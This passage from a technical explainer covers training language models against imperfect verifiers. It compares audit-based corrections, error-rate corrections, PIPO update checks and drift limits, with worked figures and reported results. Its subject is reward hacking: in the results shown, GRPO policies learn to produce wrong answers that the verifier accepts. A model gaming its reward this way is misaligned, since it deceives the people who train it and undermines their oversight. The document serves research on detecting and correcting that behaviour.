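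In a model with two parameters, for example, the gradient for correct responses might be (2, −1) and the gradient for accepted errors (2, 1). The reward gradient is their sum, (4, 0). Projection removes the first coordinate of the error gradient, leaving (0, 1).

| Update | Direction of the step | Rate of change in correct responses | Rate of change in accepted errors | Rate of change in acceptance |
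|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gradient only | (4, 0) | +8 | +8 | +16 |
| Unprojected correction, λ = 2 | (0, −2) | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Projected correction, λ = 10 | (4, −10) | +18 | −2 | +16 |

Both corrections reduce accepted errors at the same rate, but only the projected one keeps acceptance rising as fast as before. The projected correction must be larger to do this, and accepted errors would still increase if λ were below 8. If the two gradients had pointed in exactly the same direction, projection would have removed the whole correction, and audits could not have helped.

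The method's main theorem makes three assumptions:

- The probabilities of correct responses and accepted errors change smoothly with the parameters, and both stay above zero.
- The audits cover every accepted error that the policy produces.
- The projected correction stays strong enough throughout training. Specifically, the squared length of the projected error gradient, divided by the acceptance rate, is always at least κ times the hacked share, for some positive constant κ.

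Let D be an upper limit on how strongly the reward gradient pushes the policy towards accepted errors, measured as the growth rate of the log-odds that an accepted response is wrong. Under exact gradients, the hacked share q at time t then satisfies

q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) · q(0) + D/(4λκ) · (1 − e^(−λκt))

One part of the bound fades over time, and the other remains as long as the verifier rewards errors. For example, if D is 0.4 and λκ is 1, the bound approaches 10%, whatever the initial hacked share. Doubling λκ lowers this to 5% if D stays the same.

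Auditing every accepted response is the least realistic assumption, but random audits can replace it in practice. If the trainer audits each accepted response with probability 0.25 and gives each error it finds a weight of four, the estimated gradient is right on average but noisy. In a batch with four accepted errors, the auditor has a 32% chance of seeing none of them. Auditing a fixed set of responses is riskier because some errors never get audited. In a small neural network, accepted errors were still common at the end of training when the fixed set covered few of the errors.

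### What the audits achieved

Moya and colleagues tested the correction on the digit-replacement task, where ordinary GRPO had earned almost full reward while getting almost no answers right. The table gives averages over five runs, and its first two rows repeat the no-audit results.

| Training | Share of accepted responses audited | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
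| GRPO | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Unprojected correction | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Projected correction | Half | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| Unprojected correction | Half | 97.2% | 1.9% |
| Projected correction | A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Unprojected correction | A quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |

The audits reversed the outcome, and a quarter of them worked almost as well as the full set. Correctness reached 95.2% with an average of 72 labels per run, whereas full auditing used 293.

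The projection helped earlier in training but did not improve the final result. After five rounds with full auditing, correctness on a separate set of prompts was 85.0% with projection and 65.6% without. By then, acceptance had fallen below its starting value in four of the five runs without projection, although it later recovered. These intermediate figures come from only 32 responses per run.

Audits can also supply a training signal when the verifier supplies none. If all the responses to a prompt pass the verifier, GRPO gets no signal from that prompt, even if some of the responses are wrong. The audit correction can still update the policy if the audits find errors in some of those responses but not in others.

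The task favoured audits because a short program could label every answer without error and the model was small. People who audit real code will miss some bugs, and they may miss the same ones as the tests. A quarter of accepted responses is also a lot to audit when a training run generates millions. No run simply changed the reward of each audited error from 1 to 0, which would show whether a separate correction is worth the trouble. None of the runs had a KL penalty, so they don't show how audits and a drift limit work together.

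### Correcting for known error rates

An audit labels individual responses. A cheaper approach estimates how often the verifier is wrong and adjusts every reward accordingly. Cai and colleagues model the verifier as a source of random noise that accepts each wrong response with probability a and rejects each correct one with probability b. Their *backward correction* replaces the verdict, 1 or 0, with

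corrected reward = (verdict − a) / (1 − a − b)

When a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, an accepted response gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. A correct response then averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 ≈ 1 and a wrong one averages 0, the same as with a perfect verifier.

Their *forward correction* needs only b. It multiplies the gradient of each accepted response by b and that of each rejected response by b − 1. In the example, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8, and they average zero for correct responses and −0.7 for wrong ones. Training therefore makes wrong responses less likely, which makes correct ones more likely because the probabilities must add up to 1.

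Neither correction separates accepted errors from correct responses, because every accepted response still gets the same number. For example, a buggy program that passes its tests every time gets 1.29 at every attempt, more than the uncorrected reward of 1, because the formula is based on wrong responses passing only 10% of the time. The noise model also rules out reward hacking by assumption. If errors are random, the acceptance rate equals 0.1 plus 0.7 times the share of correct responses, so acceptance can't rise while correctness falls. Errors that depend on content leave a bias, which grows when the features that cause verifier errors also affect what the policy is likely to write. In that case, Cai and colleagues recommend combining the correction with a better verifier.

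GRPO's normalization can cancel the correction. Suppose two of four programs pass, and the corrected rewards are 1.29, 1.29, −0.14 and −0.14. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same values the uncorrected rewards give. The corrected runs therefore skipped normalization and used the corrected rewards directly.

In one experiment, a simulated verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected either 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on their format. Before training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 20.3% on six mathematics benchmarks. Uncorrected training lowered this to 17.6%, while the backward and forward corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. Some of the gain may come from dropping GRPO's normalization, which also changed between the runs. The simulation used a scrambling function to choose which wrong answers to accept,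 so no trick worked across many prompts, unlike the exploits in the coding experiments.

Another experiment used the real errors of a rule-based checker. A small language model rechecked a tenth of the answers that the checker had rejected, and the trainer used the results to keep an estimate of b up to date. With this estimate, the forward correction beat ordinary training on the checker's rewards by 1.4 to 2.4 points on average, depending on the policy model. The rechecks add new information, but only about rejected answers. The estimate assumes that every accepted answer was correct, so the experiment provides no evidence about wrong answers that the checker accepted.

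The team also tested the corrections with wrong estimates of the error rates. The true rates were 0.1 for false acceptance and 0.2 for false rejection. The backward correction worked well when the estimates were too low and got worse when they were too high. With estimates of 0.2 and 0.3, its denominator falls from 0.7 to 0.5, and an accepted response gets a reward of 1.6 instead of 1.29. Random variation in the verdicts then has a larger effect on each update. The forward correction has no denominator, and its results hardly changed across the tested range.

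This robustness covers only errors in a constant false acceptance rate, and training can change that rate. Regular audits would detect the change, but a trainer who has the audit labels could use them directly.

### Checking each update against the verifier's score

Ordinary training never checks what an update did. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning*, add such a check with a method called PIPO. After each update, PIPO compares the average verifier reward on the new batch with the averages from recent batches:

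feedback = (new average − mean of recent averages) / standard deviation of recent averages

It then takes another step on the previous batch, multiplying each response's advantage by this feedback. The extra step reinforces the previous update if the average reward rose and partly reverses it if the average reward fell. A separate setting controls the strength of the reversal.

The method can catch updates that went wrong because of an unlucky sample. The paper reports that adding PIPO to several training algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, gave consistent gains in mathematics, coding and tool use. But the check is approximate. If recent average rewards were 0.40, 0.42, 0.44 and 0.50, a new average of 0.47 counts as an improvement, even though reward has just fallen from 0.50. A batch of easy prompts can also count as an improvement when the policy is no better.

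PIPO's feedback comes from the same verifier as the training reward, so it adds no new information about correctness. Suppose recent acceptance rates were 44%, 46%, 45% and 45%, and the harmful update from the testing example then raises the rate to 47%. The feedback would be +2.4, so PIPO would take a second step in the same direction with all advantages multiplied by 2.4, including those of incorrect answers that the verifier accepted.

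Controllers that adjust a drift limit automatically may rely on even less information. Ziegler and colleagues' controller, which steers KL towards a target, responds only to the measured divergence, so it would make the same adjustment whether the policy had learned better reasoning or a way to fool the judge. Either kind of control could use audited correctness instead of the verifier's score. The supply of labels would then limit how quickly it could respond, because an estimate of correctness from 100 audited responses has a standard error of about five percentage points.

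### Combining audits with a drift limit

Audits and drift limits can compensate for each other's weaknesses. Auditing a sample gives information about one policy, but training then changes that policy. A drift limit keeps later, unaudited policies close to the audited one, so the information carries over to them.

Suppose a trainer checks 300 random responses from the reference policy and finds no accepted errors. The trainer can then be 95% confident that accepted errors make up less than 1% of that policy's responses. If so, the bound given earlier implies that any policy within 0.02 nats of the reference produces accepted errors at most 3.6% of the time. This ceiling rises quickly with distance from the reference, so combining this check with a drift limit only works well for small amounts of drift.

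To let the policy drift further, the trainer can reset the reference to the current policy and audit again. Without new audits, each stage's bound must start from the previous stage's worst case. Under a limit of 0.02 nats per stage, the highest possible rate of accepted errors then grows from 3.6% after the first stage to about 8% after the second and 14% after the third. If another 300 checks find no errors, the bound for the new reference returns to 1%, though repeated audits each need a stricter confidence level. If the checks find errors, the trainer can return to the last policy that passed and repair the verifier before continuing.
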